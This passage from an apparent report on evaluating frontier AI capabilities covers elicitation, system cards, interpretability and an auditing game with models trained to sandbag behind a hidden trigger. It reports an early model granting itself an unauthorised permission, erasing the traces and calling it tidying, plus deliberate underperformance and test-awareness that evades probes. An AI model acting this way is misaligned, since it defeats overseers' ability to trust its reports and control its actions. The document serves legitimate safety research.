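Eliciting a model's best performance also differs from measuring its average. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends that people step in when an agent gets stuck on something unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA or a broken server. This is impractical across hundreds of tasks but feasible for a few. The evaluator must record each intervention, since the result includes the person's help.

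Developers' promises about elicitation are less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, one of which concerns elicitation. It quotes one developer's promise to use prompting, fine-tuning and agentic tools. The median framework scored 18 per cent overall and the best scored 34 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still score only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk. The scores reflect written commitments, so a company's tests may be better or worse than its framework suggests.

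If a company's framework doesn't say how much fine-tuning or inference budget evaluators will use, an outsider can't tell whether a model failed a test after a serious effort to elicit the capability or a brief one. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. They add that better scaffolds may require new safeguards even when the model stays the same, so a developer would have to repeat its elicitation after release.

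### What system cards use internal analysis for

Developers publish system cards, which report a model's test results and safety checks. Anthropic's 2026 cards use internal analysis a great deal, but mainly as evidence about honesty and intent. Their conclusions about capability are based on tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model falls short of the higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, because in tests it still had several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below it. To measure how well Opus 5.5 could run a simulated influence campaign, Anthropic tested a variant with reduced safety training. This is a form of elicitation, because refusals could otherwise hide ability. To assess AI research ability, the company relied on its own measures of how much the model speeds up development and on external testing.

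The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 follows the same pattern. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic had expert teams attempt difficult biology projects with the model's help, and graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thezvi agrees that the model is below the higher threshold for biology, but objects that the card doesn't explain what score would have crossed it.

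Internal analysis can help explain why a model acted as it did, which is a different question from what it can do. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Mythos Preview that inserted code to give itself a permission it shouldn't have had, then removed the traces and described this as innocent tidying. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and a tool that puts activations into words described a "cleanup to avoid detection". The model's actions had already shown that it could do this, and the readings helped explain why it did. Anthropic also reported in June that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions while its internal states indicated awareness that they were transgressive.

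Even the check for deliberate underperformance has mostly relied on text. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model graded 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging or refusal. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that a model hiding its abilities might not mention this in its visible reasoning. Anthropic came closer to using internals as evidence about capability in another experiment in the system card, which suppressed the model's representations of being in a test, including during a test of biology knowledge. If a score rises when these representations are suppressed, the model was probably underperforming on purpose.

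For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed whole transcripts from behavioural audits. In 43 per cent of them, internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. This gap also matters for capability tests, because a model that suspects it is being tested could try harder or less hard than usual. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks the model's suspicion makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

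Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and lists among its limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. All these documents come from one developer, so other developers may use internal analysis differently.

### Five models, two of them hiding what they can do

Examining a model's internals could add most to a capability claim when the model may be sandbagging, or concealing its abilities during a test. Mahran proves that if a model draws every distinction that a weaker model draws, there is a way of answering that would make it behave exactly like the weaker one, so that no behavioural test could tell them apart. The proof doesn't show that a real model could work out such answers. But a claim based only on behaviour that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the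 model was cooperating.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors can do without that assumption. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. They trained two to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three were benign, though two of these had odd habits meant to look suspicious. A blue team of similar size had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how the models were trained. The table gives the blue team's confidence that each model was sandbagging.

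| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 70-billion-parameter model, sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Same original model, sandbagging only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign 8-billion-parameter model, padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

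In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It classified only Oak correctly, and recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. Its high estimates that models were sandbagging are probably exaggerated, because winning required at least 90 per cent confidence that each sandbagger was sandbagging, but its ranking of the models was still poor.

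Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's mistakes looked like a weaker model's genuine errors, while the benign models' habits looked deliberate. An automated analyst flagged Baobab's score of almost exactly 50 per cent on a science test as suspicious. Prompting failed because benign models often improved as much as sandbaggers did, sometimes in response to unrelated text.

Yew and Cedar illustrate a problem Mahran describes, in which a test for concealment flags models that are actually weak and misses those that imitate weakness well. Yew was a small model, but the team thought it was larger, so they expected more from it and became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed.

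Probes did better. The team trained them to tell from a model's activations whether it was playing an honest or a dishonest character. On Cedar, the readings were clearly raised across many tests. Later analysis showed that they were higher when Cedar was sandbagging than when the trigger had unlocked it, even after accounting for whether its answers were right. This is good evidence that a model's activations can reveal something that is not visible in its behaviour.

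The team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, and its caution was partly justified. Double negatives set off the probes on Baobab and Oak. On Oak, the readings were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it wasn't. On noughts and crosses, Cedar's readings tended to be higher in games it played well than in games it lost on purpose. A raised reading also doesn't establish how much better the model could do. At most, it is evidence that a low score may be misleading.

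After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders on the two sandbaggers. One feature, labelled as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be wrong, was more active in Cedar during tests than in ordinary chat, but its strength correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging. The original model wasn't sandbagging, yet one of its most active features during tests was for refusing unethical requests, so an auditor could easily have accused it of sandbagging too.

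### Training as elicitation

In phase two, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned a model on one correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model, and measured how much the fine-tuned model's score on that task improved. Cedar improved so much that the team became almost certain it was sandbagging. The team ran out of time to do this for Oak on the hacking puzzles. It ended up judging two of the five models correctly. Later analysis showed that training on one solution would have raised Oak's score on those puzzles by about 35 percentage points.

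Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Training on a single example recovered the full hidden ability of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved benign models too. The benign model Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, so the team continued to suspect it. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100 per cent because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the moves in the example.

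An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do after fine-tuning doesn't need to separate these cases. But the score after fine-tuning may overstate the model's hidden ability. Oak gained only 13 points on the hacking puzzles when given its trigger, far less than training would have added. The fine-tuned score is appropriate if attackers can fine-tune the model, as they can when its weights are public, but otherwise it may overstate what they could get from it.

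The example also had to come from the right task. Training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its hacking score, and training models not to refuse harmful requests didn't help with either sandbagger. For open-ended work such as research, nobody may be able to write a correct example. Reinforcement learning could replace the example where someone can judge the results, but a model that always underperforms would never produce a success to reward.

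These models may also have been easier to unlock than one that sandbags for reasons of its own, which might resist training. But a model that has to reason about when to underperform might reveal the sandbagging in its chain of thought. The red team also wasn't allowed to train its models against probes, and earlier work had shown that such training can hide the signals probes detect. The study had one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round, so it can't provide reliable detection rates.

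### Auditing the passes inside successful runs

Evaluators could also combine elicitation and internal audits in sequence, first using their best tools, scaffolds and budgets to get the strongest trajectories they can, then examining the forward passes within them. Anthropic's review of Mythos 5.2 transcripts is a close precedent, but it looked for awareness of being tested, not for ability. The assessment below of this approach's use for capability claims is inferred from the methods described so far.

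The main benefit of combining the two methods is that the auditor can examine late steps in the context where they occur. If an agent solves a hard problem, internal readings at the decisive step could help show whether it worked out the solution or copied it from a web page, which affects how likely it is to solve a new problem. In a failed run, probes might suggest that the model had recognised an error it didn't correct, or needed a tool it didn't call. The evaluator could then use these findings to change the scaffold or the training and try to elicit the capability again.

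Comparing text with activations can also make concealment harder. Mahran shows that if an evaluator checks a source of evidence the model controls, such as its written reasoning, against sources it can't influence, the model can hide only what all the other sources miss. The double negatives that misled the probes on Baobab give reason to doubt that activations are always beyond the model's influence.

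Describing a model's activations at every token it writes would take a lot of compute. If a successful run uses 30 million tokens and only 3 per cent of them are new text, as in one of the long coding sessions mentioned earlier, the model writes 900,000 tokens. Describing each of these with a natural language autoencoder, at 500 tokens per description and for only one layer, would take 450 million tokens, fifteen times as many as the run itself. If resampling first identified twenty important steps, describing 50 tokens at each would take only 500,000 tokens. An attribution graph for one token at each step would add 20 to 40 hours of a trained person's time. The resampling would also take compute, and the selection might miss a step that matters.

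An outside auditor may not be able to do this, because it requires the model's weights and a record of everything the tools returned. *Position* (2026) uses "audit gap" for the mismatch between the access that a kind of evidence assumes and the access an independent verifier has. If only the developer can take the readings, others have to trust its account of them.

Auditors also need to check the readings before including them in a report. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) tests whether reports written by language models rely on internal evidence that belongs to a different case. An auditor could run the same test by swapping in readings from an unrelated run. If the report reaches the same conclusion and cites the swapped readings as support, the original readings probably gave that conclusion little support either.

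Even a careful audit covers only the trajectories that elicitation has found. If a model discovers a particular attack once in every thousand runs, an evaluator who makes 100 runs has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. The audit would then have no forward passes from that attack to examine. With 10,000 runs, the evaluator will almost certainly find it.
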